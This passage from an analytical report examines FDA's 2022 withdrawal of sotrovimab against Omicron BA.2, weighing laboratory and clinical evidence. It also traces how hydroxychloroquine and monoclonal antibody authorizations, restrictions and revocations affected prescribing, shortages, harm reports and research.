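The FDA ended the use of sotrovimab across the United States on April 5, 2022, because laboratory tests and calculations suggested that it would not work against BA.2, a form of Omicron. The agency had no results from patients with BA.2. Doctors in Britain kept using the drug, and researchers there later reported that high-risk patients who received it during the BA.2 period did well.

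GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) and Vir Biotechnology developed sotrovimab from an antibody found in a person who had recovered from SARS, the related disease that spread in 2003. It binds to a part of the spike protein that changes little between variants, so it kept most of its activity in the first Omicron wave, when REGEN-COV and Lilly's combination failed. Its main trial, COMET-ICE, tested it against the original virus. According to the British product information, *Summary of Product Characteristics for Xevudy* (sotrovimab's brand name), 6 of 528 treated outpatients went into hospital or died, compared with 30 of 529 on placebo, an estimated reduction of 79 percent (confidence interval 50 to 91 percent).

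### From "unknown" to "unlikely to be effective"

In February 2022, tests on artificial particles carrying BA.2's spike protein showed a 16-fold reduction in susceptibility to sotrovimab. The FDA wrote that the clinical relevance of this was unknown. At the time, BA.2 caused about 4 percent of US infections. On March 17, GSK sent the FDA results from tests on live virus, which showed a similar reduction, 15.7-fold. Eight days later, the FDA stopped the drug's use in the Northeast and announced that the authorized dose was unlikely to work against BA.2.

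The fold reduction had barely changed, but BA.2 had spread. CDC's modeled estimate of its share of infections was 35 percent nationally for the week ending March 19, and above half in the two northeastern regions. FDA soon excluded three more regions in the Midwest and West from the authorization, according to the American Hospital Association (2022). American Pharmaceutical Review reported in *FDA Updates Sotrovimab Emergency Use Authorization* that by April 5 the estimate exceeded 50 percent in all ten regions.

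FDA had also stopped relying on the fold reduction alone, which is a poor guide to what happens in a patient. The February review lists five laboratory results for BA.2, ranging from 10-fold to 60-fold, but the concentrations needed to stop BA.2 differed by a factor of only 2.9. Most of the spread in fold reductions came from the older virus each laboratory used for comparison. As with hydroxychloroquine, it is more useful to ask whether patients have enough of the drug in their bodies.

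### Drug levels in patients

In the live-virus tests, the EC50 against BA.2 averaged 0.97 micrograms per milliliter (µg/mL). The average peak level in patients' blood after the authorized 500 mg infusion was 118 µg/mL, about 120 times as high. *Sotrovimab versus usual care in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* (Horby, Emberson and colleagues, 2025) cites a ratio of around 100 as a reason to think the drug could still help.

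FDA set a stricter test in its March memorandum, asking whether the drug would reach its EC90 (the concentration that gives 90 percent of the maximum effect) in the lungs. The EC90 was 6.8 µg/mL for one sample of BA.2 and 14.8 µg/mL for another. Only a fraction of the antibody in blood passes into the lungs, so the blood level a patient would need is the EC90 divided by that fraction. FDA used fractions of 6.5 and 12 percent from studies of other antibodies, while the drug's sponsor used 25 percent from a study of sotrovimab in monkeys.

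| Lung level as a share of blood level | Blood level needed, first BA.2 sample | Blood level needed, second BA.2 sample |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5% (FDA) | 105 µg/mL | 228 µg/mL |
| 12% (FDA) | 57 µg/mL | 123 µg/mL |
| 25% (sponsor) | 27 µg/mL | 59 µg/mL |

The first two rows are FDA's figures, and the third applies the same formula to the sponsor's fraction. The average patient's blood level would peak at 118 µg/mL, below the highest of these required levels. Under FDA's more favorable assumptions, most patients would stay above the required level for only one to five days, which the agency thought might not be enough. With the sponsor's fraction, the peak is two to four times the required level. The average blood level 29 days after the infusion was 24.5 µg/mL, close to the 27 µg/mL needed for the first sample.

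The answer therefore depends heavily on a number that nobody had measured in COVID-19 patients. FDA's pharmacologists could be much more confident about hydroxychloroquine, because the ratio of free drug to EC50 was far below 1 with either laboratory's figure. For sotrovimab, FDA acknowledged that the method's predictive accuracy "has not been established", that nobody had confirmed that an EC90 measured in a dish applies in the body, and that Omicron seemed to multiply more in the upper airways than earlier variants did, which makes the drug's level in the lungs less relevant.

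FDA's second calculation used patient results from COMET-TAIL, a trial that compared the 500 mg infusion with injections into muscle. The trial's organizers stopped giving the 250 mg injection early because more patients were hospitalized or died on that dose than on the higher doses. FDA took the 250 mg injection, used against the Delta variant, as its benchmark for inadequate treatment. It then compared this benchmark with the 500 mg infusion against BA.2, adjusting each drug level for the amount needed to neutralize the virus.

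According to the product information, sotrovimab's EC50 was 0.4 times as high for Delta as for the original virus and 15.7 times as high for BA.2, so BA.2 required about 40 times as much antibody as Delta. Doubling the dose, even if it is given by infusion, is unlikely to make up that difference.

This benchmark also makes a ratio of 100 or 120 less reassuring. If only a third of the 250 mg injection reached the blood, the level would still have been roughly 800 times Delta's EC50, yet that dose performed worse than the others. However, COMET-TAIL had no placebo group, so the low dose may have helped patients somewhat. In February, FDA also did not yet know which variants most participants had.

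Both calculations concern the 500 mg dose. Vir Biotechnology (2022) announced on March 25 that the two companies were preparing data to support a higher dose. FDA agreed that this might overcome the problem but said it had too little data to recommend a specific dose. It also worried that giving too little antibody could encourage resistant viruses, including some that might resist other antibodies.

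### What a neutralization test leaves out

An antibody is shaped like a Y. Its arms bind to the virus, and its stem can attract immune cells that destroy the virus or infected cells. A standard neutralization test contains no immune cells, so it measures only how well the arms keep the virus out of cells. If immune cells account for much of sotrovimab's benefit, the test will underestimate that benefit.

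This argument has a limit, because the antibody's stem can recruit immune cells only while its arms hold on to their target. A mutation that prevented binding would end both neutralization and recruitment. BA.2 weakened neutralization but did not eliminate it, so the antibody could plausibly still recruit some immune cells.

*Comparative effectiveness of sotrovimab and molnupiravir for prevention of severe covid-19 outcomes* (Zheng, Green and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which sotrovimab restricted BA.2 in the lungs of hamsters, although BA.2 had shown marked resistance to the drug in cell cultures. It also cites preliminary British surveillance data in which patients' risk of hospital admission after sotrovimab was similar in the BA.1 and BA.2 periods. Neither result establishes how much the drug helped people.

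### The OpenSAFELY study

Zheng and colleagues used OpenSAFELY, a system for analyzing the health records of 24 million people in England. They compared high-risk outpatients who received sotrovimab with those who received molnupiravir, an antiviral pill. They counted hospital admissions and deaths from COVID-19 within 28 days.

| | Main period, mostly BA.1 | Later period, mostly BA.2 |
|---|---|---|
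| Dates of treatment | Dec 16, 2021 – Feb 10, 2022 | Feb 16 – May 1, 2022 |
| Events with sotrovimab | 32 of 3,331 (0.96%) | 57 of 5,979 (0.95%) |
| Events with molnupiravir | 55 of 2,689 (2.05%) | 40 of 1,970 (2.03%) |
| Adjusted reduction with sotrovimab | 46% (12 to 67%) | 56% (29 to 73%) |

If sotrovimab had stopped working against BA.2, its advantage over molnupiravir should have shrunk in the later period, but it did not. The lack of an untreated group does not weaken this result much. The comparison would overstate sotrovimab's benefit only if molnupiravir harmed patients, and in its own trial molnupiravir reduced hospitalizations and deaths by about 30 percent. If anything, the comparison should make sotrovimab look less effective than it was.

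The more serious problem is how doctors chose between the drugs. In the main period, NHS England recommended both, and the choice often depended on whether a clinic could give infusions. After February 10, it ranked molnupiravir third, for patients who could not have the other treatments. In this later period, the molnupiravir patients were older, averaging 61 compared with 58, and more of them had heart disease and diabetes. The researchers adjusted for these differences but could not adjust for how ill patients seemed when first assessed. They called the BA.2 analysis exploratory and advised caution.

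The death rates give some reason to suspect such a bias. In the main period, the death rate from COVID-19 was about three times as high with molnupiravir as with sotrovimab (18 deaths against 7). In the BA.2 period it was more than six times as high (19 against 9), although sotrovimab was weaker against BA.2 in the laboratory. The numbers are small and unadjusted, but one would expect the gap to widen if frailer patients were increasingly getting molnupiravir.

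The researchers also sorted patients by date, not by variant. BA.2 had just passed half of English infections when the later period began, so some patients in that period had BA.1. However, sotrovimab patients had more organ transplants and blood diseases, which would make the drug look less effective. On balance, the study makes a complete loss of effect unlikely, but it cannot measure how much effect remained.

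*Evaluation of outpatient treatment for non-hospitalised patients with COVID-19*, from a regional British clinic, reports COVID-19 admissions in 2 sotrovimab patients (1.2 percent), compared with 3.0 percent of untreated patients. The untreated patients had declined treatment or were already recovering, and there were too few admissions to draw a conclusion.

FDA could not have waited for the OpenSAFELY result, which covers patients treated up to May 1 and appeared in November. A randomized trial would also have come too late for the April decision, but its results could have shown whether to reverse that decision. The trial would have needed about 4,600 patients to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in hospitalizations and deaths from 2 percent to 1 percent. In less than eleven weeks, nearly 8,000 patients in the OpenSAFELY records took one of the two drugs, so England could probably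 have run such a trial.

### Decisions in Europe, Britain and the WHO

Britain's drug regulator, the MHRA, had approved sotrovimab conditionally in December 2021. After FDA's decision, it told The BMJ that it was in contact with FDA and reviewing whether the drug's benefits still outweighed its risks. It kept the approval and the 500 mg dose. The British product information, revised in August 2022, gives the same 15.7-fold reduction that FDA cited but describes its clinical relevance as "not known", much as FDA had in February. NHS England continued to recommend sotrovimab as a first choice alongside the antiviral Paxlovid.

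The European Union had given sotrovimab a full marketing authorization on December 17, 2021, according to the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's *European Commission grants EU Marketing Authorisation for SARS-CoV-2 Neutralising Antibody Xevudy (Sotrovimab)* (2021). The European Medicines Agency (EMA) left it in place and warned doctors instead. In December 2022, the EMA's emergency task force concluded in its *ETF statement on the loss of activity of anti-spike protein monoclonal antibodies* (2022) that antibodies would probably not help against newer variants such as BQ.1. For BA.2, it considered the effect on patients unknown because there were still no clinical trial data. *Effectiveness of pharmacological treatments for COVID-19 due to SARS-CoV-2* (Garcia Vidal, González and colleagues, 2025) notes that sotrovimab was still authorized in the EU in February 2024. The EMA did not advise doctors to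 avoid it and the other older antibodies until December 2024, in its *ETF statement on the loss of activity of anti-spike protein monoclonal antibodies* (2024).

The World Health Organization took a position closer to FDA's, advising against sotrovimab in its treatment guideline in September 2022. Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdog warns on waning effectiveness of antibody Covid drugs* (2022) reported that WHO and FDA had gone further than the EMA by withdrawing recommendations for some antibodies that Omicron had probably made obsolete.

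These bodies largely agreed about the laboratory results but disagreed about what to do while the effect on patients was uncertain. FDA's terms allowed use only where the drug was likely to help, so doubt counted against it. In Britain and the EU, the drug had an ordinary or conditional approval, and regulators left that approval in force until they had stronger evidence that the drug didn't work.

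### RECOVERY's randomized result

In the British RECOVERY trial, between January 2022 and March 2024, Horby and colleagues randomly assigned 1,723 hospital patients with COVID-19 pneumonia to usual care with or without sotrovimab. Nearly all the viruses they sequenced were Omicron, mainly BA.1, BA.2, BA.5 and XBB.

Among all patients, 177 of 828 assigned to sotrovimab (21 percent) died within 28 days, compared with 201 of 895 in usual care (22 percent). The estimated death rate was 5 percent lower with the drug, and the confidence interval ranged from 23 percent lower to 16 percent higher.

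The investigators' main analysis was instead limited to patients with more than the median amount of a viral protein in their blood. These patients had not yet cleared the infection and were more likely to die. In this group, 82 of 355 patients (23 percent) died with sotrovimab and 106 of 365 (29 percent) died without it, a reduction of 25 percent (confidence interval 1 to 44 percent).

This result is the best evidence that sotrovimab could still save lives in the Omicron period, but it only just rules out the possibility of no effect. The investigators chose the high-protein group after recruitment closed, though before they saw results by treatment. Among the remaining patients, 95 of 473 died with sotrovimab (20 percent) and 95 of 530 died without it (18 percent). The trial was also much smaller than planned, because admissions fell and the funding ended. The investigators would have wanted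 about 5,500 patients.

The RECOVERY trial can't show whether FDA was right about outpatients. It tested sotrovimab in hospital patients, for whom FDA had never authorized the drug. They had been ill for a median of six days, and 85 percent needed oxygen or a ventilator. Outpatients received the drug earlier and had a far lower risk of death. Antibodies generally work better early in an infection, so a benefit in hospital patients is a reason to expect one in outpatients too. But the trial covered several variants and did not report a separate result for BA.2.

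The trial also used 1,000 mg, twice the authorized dose. That would raise the average peak in blood to about 235 µg/mL, just above the highest level in FDA's calculation. The trial therefore fits the companies' case for a higher dose at least as well as the case for keeping the 500 mg dose.

### The cost of each error

If sotrovimab still worked, FDA took a helpful treatment away from high-risk patients by ending its use. If it no longer worked, continuing its use would have given patients an ineffective infusion during the few days when another drug could have helped them.

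The harm from either mistake depended on what else a patient could take. In their main trials, Paxlovid cut hospitalizations and deaths by about 89 percent, remdesivir by 87 percent, sotrovimab by 79 percent and molnupiravir by 30 percent. The trials enrolled different patients, most of them unvaccinated, so these figures are only roughly comparable. Assuming sotrovimab either kept its full effect against BA.2 or lost it completely, it would be the better choice only if the chance that it still worked, multiplied by 79 percent, exceeded the alternative's percentage reduction.

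Sotrovimab was not the better choice for a patient who could take Paxlovid, even if sotrovimab certainly worked. For a patient whose only alternative was molnupiravir, sotrovimab was better if the chance that it still worked was above 38 percent (30 divided by 79). The OpenSAFELY results suggest that the chance was above that. For a patient with no alternative, even a small chance would justify the infusion, because serious reactions were rare. In RECOVERY, 12 of 781 treated patients had an infusion reaction, and nine of those 12 needed no treatment for it.

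FDA considered the alternatives to sotrovimab, and its notice of the first regional limits listed Paxlovid, remdesivir, molnupiravir and the antibody bebtelovimab as treatments that should work against BA.2. Some patients could not take Paxlovid with their other medicines, and FDA did not consider remdesivir an adequate substitute for everyone, because it requires infusions on three consecutive days. Bebtelovimab mattered most for these patients, and it was not among the options that NHS England ranked. But US patients who switched to it gave up a drug supported by a strong trial for one with only an early-phase trial, though bebtelovimab's laboratory results were strong and sotrovimab's were weak.

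The laboratory evidence was enough to place sotrovimab behind Paxlovid and remdesivir, but too uncertain to show that patients with no other option would gain nothing. FDA could have reserved the drug for those patients, since a restriction can limit who receives a product as well as where. In March, FDA had advised doctors outside the Northeast to consider the alternatives first. England's policy carried the opposite risk because it kept sotrovimab as a first choice, which allowed doctors to give a possibly ineffective drug to patients who could have taken Paxlovid.

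## What the decisions changed in prescribing, supply and research

FDA's decisions could affect patients only through doctors and hospitals, who often did not act on them. Doctors began prescribing hydroxychloroquine before FDA authorized it and had mostly stopped before FDA revoked the authorization. In January 2022, FDA restricted two antibody treatments, leaving no patient in the country eligible, but hospitals reported giving more than 158,000 doses afterward.

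### The rise in hydroxychloroquine prescribing

The best national figures come from *Hydroxychloroquine and Chloroquine Prescribing Patterns by Provider Specialty Following Initial Reports* (Bull-Otterson, Gray and colleagues, 2020), which used a database covering 92 percent of the prescriptions US retail pharmacies fill. A prescription counted as new if the patient had not received either drug in the previous 12 months. About 99 percent of the prescriptions were for hydroxychloroquine.

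| Month | New, 2019 | New, 2020 | Refills and switches, 2019 | Refills and switches, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 28,741 | 30,476 | 345,244 | 352,959 |
| March | 30,737 | 222,382 | 377,222 | 536,804 |
| April | 31,748 | 106,184 | 380,199 | 456,489 |
| May | 33,140 | 37,537 | 387,761 | 436,823 |
| June | 29,871 | 38,803 | 366,750 | 461,670 |

FDA issued the EUA on March 28, so it could have affected only the last four days of March. Even if pharmacies filled new prescriptions at twice the month's average pace on those days, about 165,000 of the 222,382 would have come earlier. Using weekly data, researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital found that prescriptions had already surged in the week of March 15, probably because of off-label use for COVID-19. The French study came out on March 17, after a single day of review according to Triggle and MacDonald's *COVID-19 and a Tale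 of Three Drugs* (2025). President Trump endorsed the drug on March 19.

The new prescriptions came largely from doctors who rarely prescribed the drug. Specialists outside the fields that normally use it, notably ophthalmologists, anesthesiologists and cardiologists, wrote 1,143 new prescriptions in February and 75,569 in March. Doctors normally prescribe the drug for lupus and rheumatoid arthritis, which mostly affect women, but men's share of new prescriptions rose from 19 percent in March 2019 to 42 percent a year later.

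Hydroxychloroquine prescribing varied somewhat with local politics. *Hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19* (Madanay, McDevitt and Ubel, 2021) compared 205 media markets and found that each additional percentage point of the 2016 vote for Trump was associated with about 2 percent more weekly prescriptions after he endorsed the drug. A later study, publicized by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, also linked prescribing to county voting patterns and found no such link for two comparison drugs. Prescribing also rose sharply in the least pro-Trump markets, so partisanship explains some of the variation between places but not the surge itself.

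New prescriptions for the drug did peak after the authorization in one set of records, from 48 hospitals and other data partners. *Association Between X/Twitter and Prescribing Behavior During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Helgeson, Mudgalkar and colleagues, 2024) reports that new inpatient and outpatient prescriptions rose from a median of 559 a day before the pandemic to a high of 3,411 on April 2, five days after the EUA. They also tended to rise the day after people posted more about the drug on Twitter, though doctors and Twitter users may have been reacting to the same news.

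The April peak was probably due more to the growing number of patients than to FDA's authorization. *Evolution of Treatment Patterns for Patients Hospitalized with COVID-19* (Zalocusky, Rizzo and colleagues, 2021) covered 71,366 US inpatients and measured the share who received the drug each week. That share was highest in the study's first week, March 23 to 29, at 87 percent of patients on invasive ventilation and 54 percent of the rest. FDA authorized the drug on the Saturday of that week, when doctors were already giving it to most of their hospital patients, and the number of patients then rose.

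The EUA did not start the surge in prescribing. It did not sustain the surge outside hospitals either, since new retail prescriptions fell by half from March to April, but it may have kept April prescribing higher than it would otherwise have been.

### The fall before revocation

Hospital use of hydroxychloroquine fell most steeply between mid-April and mid-May. *Factors associated with the speed and scope of diffusion of COVID-19 therapeutics* (La, Fillmore and colleagues, 2022) tracked weekly use in the hospitals of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national health system for former military personnel. The share of COVID-19 patients admitted to intensive care who received the drug fell from 81.5 percent in the last week of March to 3.9 percent by the middle of May. Among other patients with severe disease, it fell from 53.9 to 3.7 percent.

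La and colleagues date the collapse in use to April 16, when researchers posted a preprint (a paper not yet through peer review) suggesting that high-dose chloroquine with azithromycin might harm patients. They judged this by comparing graphs of use with a calendar of events, but two other events followed within eight days. On April 21 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) advised against combining hydroxychloroquine with azithromycin in its treatment guidelines, and on April 24 FDA warned against using either malaria drug for COVID-19 outside hospitals and trials because of heart rhythm problems. Any of these three events could have changed what doctors prescribed. If FDA changed hospital practice at all, its April warning is more likely to have done so than its June revocation.

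Other researchers have attributed the decline in hydroxychloroquine use to events that came too late to explain it. Bradley, Emmons-Bell and colleagues (2021), in *Repeated cross-sectional analysis of hydroxychloroquine deimplementation in the AHA COVID-19 CVD Registry*, studied 13,957 patients in 85 US hospitals. Use fell from 55.2 percent in March and April to 4.8 percent in May and June, and then to 0.8 percent in July and August. They link the drop to randomized trials that found no benefit, but their two-month periods are too long to test this. The first of those trials appeared in a journal on May 14, when use in the VA's weekly figures was already close to zero. The review *Clinical trials and their impact on policy during COVID-19* links the decline to the pause in the World Health Organization's trial. That pause followed the *Lancet* article of May 22, which La and colleagues found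 had little effect on VA doctors because so few were still using the drug.

The revocation can therefore have changed little in hospitals. It could account for at most the last four percentage points of the decline in the registry, and RECOVERY's result had come out ten days earlier. A few hospitals kept using the drug. In July and August the median hospital gave it to no COVID-19 patients, while one gave it to 36.4 percent.

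New prescriptions at retail pharmacies did not visibly drop either. In June, half of which came after the revocation, they were slightly above May's level and 30 percent above that of June 2019. The revocation may have helped prevent a second surge that summer, when politicians and some doctors were again promoting the drug, but these figures cannot show whether it did.

### What the revocation left lawful

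Doctors could still prescribe hydroxychloroquine off-label after the revocation, because its approvals for malaria, lupus and rheumatoid arthritis did not depend on the EUA. FDA stated in the revocation letter that companies could still distribute the approved drug across state lines.

The revocation gave doctors no new freedom to prescribe hydroxychloroquine, because prescribing it to patients at home had been lawful throughout. The EUA's hospital limit applied only to tablets from the national stockpile. In Pink Sheet's account, HHS Secretary Azar seemed to expect broader use after the revocation because the EUA had limited the drug to hospital patients. He had a point about the confusion, since a doctor or pharmacist could easily have read the limit as applying to all hydroxychloroquine.

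The chloroquine products in the stockpile had no FDA approval for any disease, and without the EUA nobody could legally ship them between states. So the revocation did end access to one of the two drugs, but hardly anyone seems to have been using it, since BARDA's outcome reports include only one chloroquine patient.

Some states set their own limits on pharmacies. New Jersey required a diagnosis and a positive test on each hydroxychloroquine prescription and capped it at a 14-day supply. Texas introduced similar rules in May and let them expire in July. Bull-Otterson and colleagues do not estimate the effect of these rules, and the Texas rules began after most of the surge was over.

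### Shortages for patients with lupus and arthritis

Patients who depended on hydroxychloroquine began to have trouble getting it during the March surge. FDA wrote in its June memorandum that, by the time it issued the EUA, widespread use for COVID-19 had already made it hard to secure enough of the drug for approved uses and trials.

Fear of a shortage probably made the shortage worse. Refills in the table rose by about 160,000 in March compared with a year earlier, nearly as much as new prescriptions, which rose by 192,000. *Outpatient hydroxychloroquine prescribing at a large academic health system* reports that the system's doctors wrote 571 prescriptions in March 2020, about twice the usual monthly number. Of the 187 they wrote in the last eight days of the month, 169 continued an existing treatment, more than half were for a 90-day supply, and only two listed COVID-19 as the reason.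 Patients with lupus or arthritis were apparently stocking up. That might also explain why refills rose again nationally in June, when a 90-day supply from March would have run out.

The shortage's effect on these patients' health is harder to determine, because prescription counts do not record missed doses. The EUA is also not clearly to blame, since it released donated tablets for hospital patients, which should have somewhat eased demand on the ordinary supply. The main criticism of FDA here is that, by authorizing the drug, it indirectly supported the demand that had emptied pharmacies.

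### Trials and the research effort

Some doctors and scientists warned in 2020 that if hydroxychloroquine was widely used outside randomized trials, nobody would know whether it worked, as Triggle and MacDonald recount. Parasidis and colleagues later raised the same concern about EUAs, arguing that easy access keeps patients out of trials.

The enrolment figures are consistent with this concern but don't prove it. By mid-June 2020, ORCHID, the US placebo-controlled trial in hospital patients, had enrolled just over 400 of a planned 510. By then, RECOVERY had compared hydroxychloroquine with usual care in 4,674 British patients. Over the spring and summer, the 85 US hospitals in Bradley and colleagues' registry gave the drug to 5,167 patients, about ten times ORCHID's planned enrolment. A few of these patients may have been in trials, and many were in hospitals that had no trial to offer.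 Most of this use began before the EUA or would have been possible without it, so the loss to research came more from off-label prescribing in general than from FDA's decision.

The same registry shows how little could be learned from those patients. Among patients who received hydroxychloroquine, 20.3 percent died in hospital, compared with 13.6 percent of those who did not. Bradley and colleagues rightly did not present this difference as an estimate of the drug's effect. On admission, 81.6 percent of the treated patients had signs of lung disease, against 61.7 percent of the others, and most of the treated patients received the drug in March and April, before doctors knew that dexamethasone saved lives. The RECOVERY trial, with fewer than a third as many treated patients, found a difference of only two percentage points.

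The published research had a similar problem. When FDA's reviewers searched a federal library of COVID-19 papers in May 2020 for studies of the two malaria drugs in patients, they found 317 articles. Only 10 were observational studies that compared outcomes with and without the drugs, and the reviewers found all 10, and one other study, too poor to rely on. Triggle and MacDonald note that papers on hydroxychloroquine kept appearing in large numbers after the main trials had reported. Some of that work was needed to answer claims about early treatment and prevention. Any estimate of how much of the rest displaced research on better drugs would be a guess, because a count of papers on one drug doesn't show what the researchers would otherwise have studied.

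### Reports of harm

FDA's safety reviewers drew their 347 hydroxychloroquine reports from the agency's adverse event database, published articles and calls to poison centers. Only five of those reports mentioned the EUA. By May 6, 2020, the reviewers had also found 38 reports for chloroquine.

There were 109 cases with serious cardiac events. In 80 of them the patient had a prolonged QT interval, meaning the heart takes too long to reset electrically between beats and may develop a dangerous rhythm. Fourteen had such rhythms in the heart's lower chambers, four had a particularly dangerous form called torsades de pointes, and 25 of the 109 died. However, 92 were also taking at least one other drug that prolongs the QT interval, most often azithromycin, which the French study had promoted in combination with hydroxychloroquine.

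Another 113 cases involved serious problems outside the heart, mostly liver inflammation or abnormal liver tests. Four patients developed methemoglobinemia, in which the blood carries oxygen poorly, and two of them died. The drugs' labels did not list this condition, so FDA learned of a possible new risk from the reports.

FDA could not tell from these reports how common any of the harms were, because many events go unreported and it did not know how many people had taken the drug. Any estimate depends almost entirely on which numbers are used. Dividing the 109 cardiac cases by the 328,566 new retail prescriptions of March and April gives about one in 3,000. BARDA's outcome forms recorded ventricular arrhythmias in 6 of 1,762 patients and other cardiac events in 30, or about one in 49 if no patient had both. The forms covered hospital patients, who were much sicker than people filling retail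 prescriptions, and probably included milder events. Neither figure separates the drug's effects from those of COVID-19, which can itself damage the heart.

FDA's reviewers found one observational study of cardiac safety with a comparison group, from 25 New York hospitals. Cardiac arrest was more common in patients who took hydroxychloroquine with azithromycin than in those who took neither drug. The increase with hydroxychloroquine alone could have been due to chance. The reviewers thought that differences between the groups might explain either result.

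Randomized trials are better still, but researchers can misapply their results. Helgeson and colleagues estimated that 68,893 excess prescriptions put up to 7,655 patients in their data at risk of harm. They took from a set of nine trials an adverse event rate of 12 percent and a "number needed to harm" of nine, meaning one extra patient harmed for every nine treated. Both figures can be right only if almost nobody in the comparison groups had an adverse event, which is unlikely in people with COVID-19. The estimate also holds only if every excess prescription was for COVID-19, and it includes minor side effects as well as serious ones.

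Triggle and MacDonald cite an analysis of randomized trials that concluded hydroxychloroquine increased mortality. The analysis was dominated by RECOVERY and the WHO's Solidarity trial. RECOVERY's patients took much larger doses than the EUA suggested, so the finding does not apply directly to patients treated under the EUA. It is still a stronger reason for concern than the 25 reported deaths, because the trials assigned patients to the drug at random.

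### Antibody use after the January 2022 restriction

Doctors could still lawfully prescribe hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 because it had ordinary approval, but hospital doctors stopped doing so. Lilly's two-antibody combination and REGEN-COV had no such approval, so doctors could not lawfully use them outside the limits FDA set on January 24, 2022.

In *Administration of Anti–SARS-CoV-2 Monoclonal Antibodies*, Anderson, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2022) examined hospitals' use of the two products after the restriction. US hospitals and health systems had to report weekly how many courses they had given and how many they had left. They reported giving 158,395 doses between the restriction and June 29, 2022.

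Weekly use peaked at 91,036 doses in the week of December 22, then declined for the rest of the study. COVID-19 cases fell faster, so the number of treatments per 1,000 reported cases rose, peaking at 43 in late March, two months after the restriction. Home tests may explain part of that increase, because they kept many infections out of the official count.

Hospitals in Florida gave 24 percent of the doses, or about 38,000, and those in New York gave 20 percent, about 32,000. Each state has only 6 or 7 percent of the US population. Fourteen states used less than a tenth of their remaining stock, and 11 used more than half.

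Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, paid $450 to $750 for giving each dose. Using the lower figure, Anderson and colleagues estimated that spending on the unauthorized treatments probably exceeded $71 million. The higher figure gives about $119 million. Neither total includes the drugs themselves, which the government had already bought. If 1 percent of infections were still susceptible to the treatments, REGEN-COV's trial results imply that they prevented one hospitalization or death for every 4,500 patients, or about 35 in all.

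These totals depend on hospitals having filled in the weekly reports correctly. They leave out federal health systems, prisons and other places that gave antibodies, so the true number could be higher. Because the public data are state totals, Anderson and colleagues could not tell whether a few hospitals gave most of the doses or many gave some. No comparable data were public for other COVID-19 treatments, so no one can check in the same way whether hospitals obeyed the later restriction on sotrovimab.

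Anderson and colleagues suggest that some hospitals did not know about the restriction or misunderstood it. FDA had announced clearly that the products were no longer authorized, but it left the EUAs formally in force, so a pharmacist who looked up a product could have found an unrevoked EUA. This was a drawback of restricting the antibodies instead of revoking their EUAs, but ignorance alone does not easily explain why the rate of use was still rising in March.

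They also suggest that state governments gave conflicting guidance, citing Florida, where Governor DeSantis had attacked the restriction. Bloomberg reported on January 25 that he was promoting the treatments after the FDA had said they did not work.

FDA did not back down in its dispute with Florida, and the state closed its own antibody sites. Yet Florida hospitals went on to give more of the restricted doses than hospitals in any other state. The governor's statements may have encouraged them, or at least reassured them that the state would not object. Florida had also relied heavily on antibodies before the restriction, so its hospitals may simply have had more stock and more doctors used to ordering the drugs. New York's 32,000 doses are a reason not to put too much weight on the governor's role.

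### Controlling supply and announcing a change

The government bought the antibodies and decided where to ship them, so it could limit their use more directly than by changing an EUA. Use of the two products began to fall the week HHS announced its December 2021 pause in shipments, a month before FDA restricted them. The pause was probably not the only reason, since doctors were also learning that Omicron resisted both products.

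HHS then ended the pause and allocated 98,992 courses for the week of January 3. The doses hospitals gave after the restriction equal about 11 days' supply at that rate. If HHS had kept the pause in place, hospitals would have had much less left to give on January 24, but some high-risk patients who still had Delta in early January would have gone without a useful drug. Stopping shipments also would not have kept hospitals from using doses they already had. To prevent that, the government would have had to collect the stock, refuse to pay for giving it or take action against hospitals that used it. When Anderson and colleagues published their study in August 2022, they did not know whether insurers would pay for the doses or FDA would act against anyone.

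Control over supply strongly affected early use of the antiviral remdesivir. The drug had no approval for any disease, so doctors could not prescribe it off-label. The first trial results came out on April 29, 2020, but La and colleagues found that use in VA hospitals rose sharply only after FDA issued the EUA on May 1. Doctors had dropped hydroxychloroquine after a report of possible harm, but remdesivir use stayed high after the Solidarity trial found no benefit that October. By then, doctors were familiar with remdesivir, NIH guidelines still supported it, and it had no antiviral competitor in hospitals.

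An announcement of convincing results could alone change practice very quickly. Dexamethasone was an old, approved steroid that needed no EUA. On June 16, 2020, when RECOVERY's investigators announced that it reduced deaths, the share of all VA inpatients starting it rose from 0.35 to 2.7 percent.

Warnings worked less well when doctors and patients had no other treatment. Ivermectin, an approved drug for parasites, became popular as a COVID-19 treatment after hydroxychloroquine. It never had an EUA to revoke, so FDA could only advise against using it for COVID-19, as the WHO also did. According to Triggle and MacDonald, weekly US prescriptions nonetheless rose from about 3,600 before the pandemic to more than 39,000 in 2021. UCLA Health's *Ivermectin, hydroxychloroquine prescriptions during the COVID-19 pandemic soared far above pre-pandemic levels* describes a study of insurance claims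 that estimated nearly three million outpatient prescriptions of the two drugs for COVID-19 by June 2023, costing $272 million. Use fell by 93 percent after March 2022, once patients could get Paxlovid and other authorized treatments. Infections had also dropped steeply from their winter peak, so the new treatments were probably only part of the reason.

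## Political pressure to authorize, reauthorize and revoke

The legal standards for issuing and revoking an EUA are both low. A politician who wants either result can usually find a lawful argument for it, and FDA officials who want to refuse have no fixed standard to cite. In 2020, the White House pressed FDA to authorize treatments. In 2025, FDA revoked the EUAs for three vaccines, and HHS Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. presented this as keeping his promises.

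### The March 2020 decision

Rick Bright headed BARDA, the HHS agency that asked FDA for the hydroxychloroquine EUA. HHS removed him in April 2020, and in May he filed a whistleblower complaint with the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates abuses against federal employees. The Intercept (2020) reported his central claim, that he lost his post for resisting the administration's promotion of hydroxychloroquine and other unproven drugs. He also alleged that on March 23, four days after President Trump called hydroxychloroquine a possible "game changer", HHS general counsel Robert Charrow directed BARDA to set up a program to widen access to the drug. According to Courthouse News, patients would have entered their symptoms in an app made by Oracle instead of seeing a doctor.

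BioPharma Dive noted that much of Bright's 89-page complaint concerns disputes with his boss, Robert Kadlec, that predate the one over the drug and involve contracts for companies with political connections.

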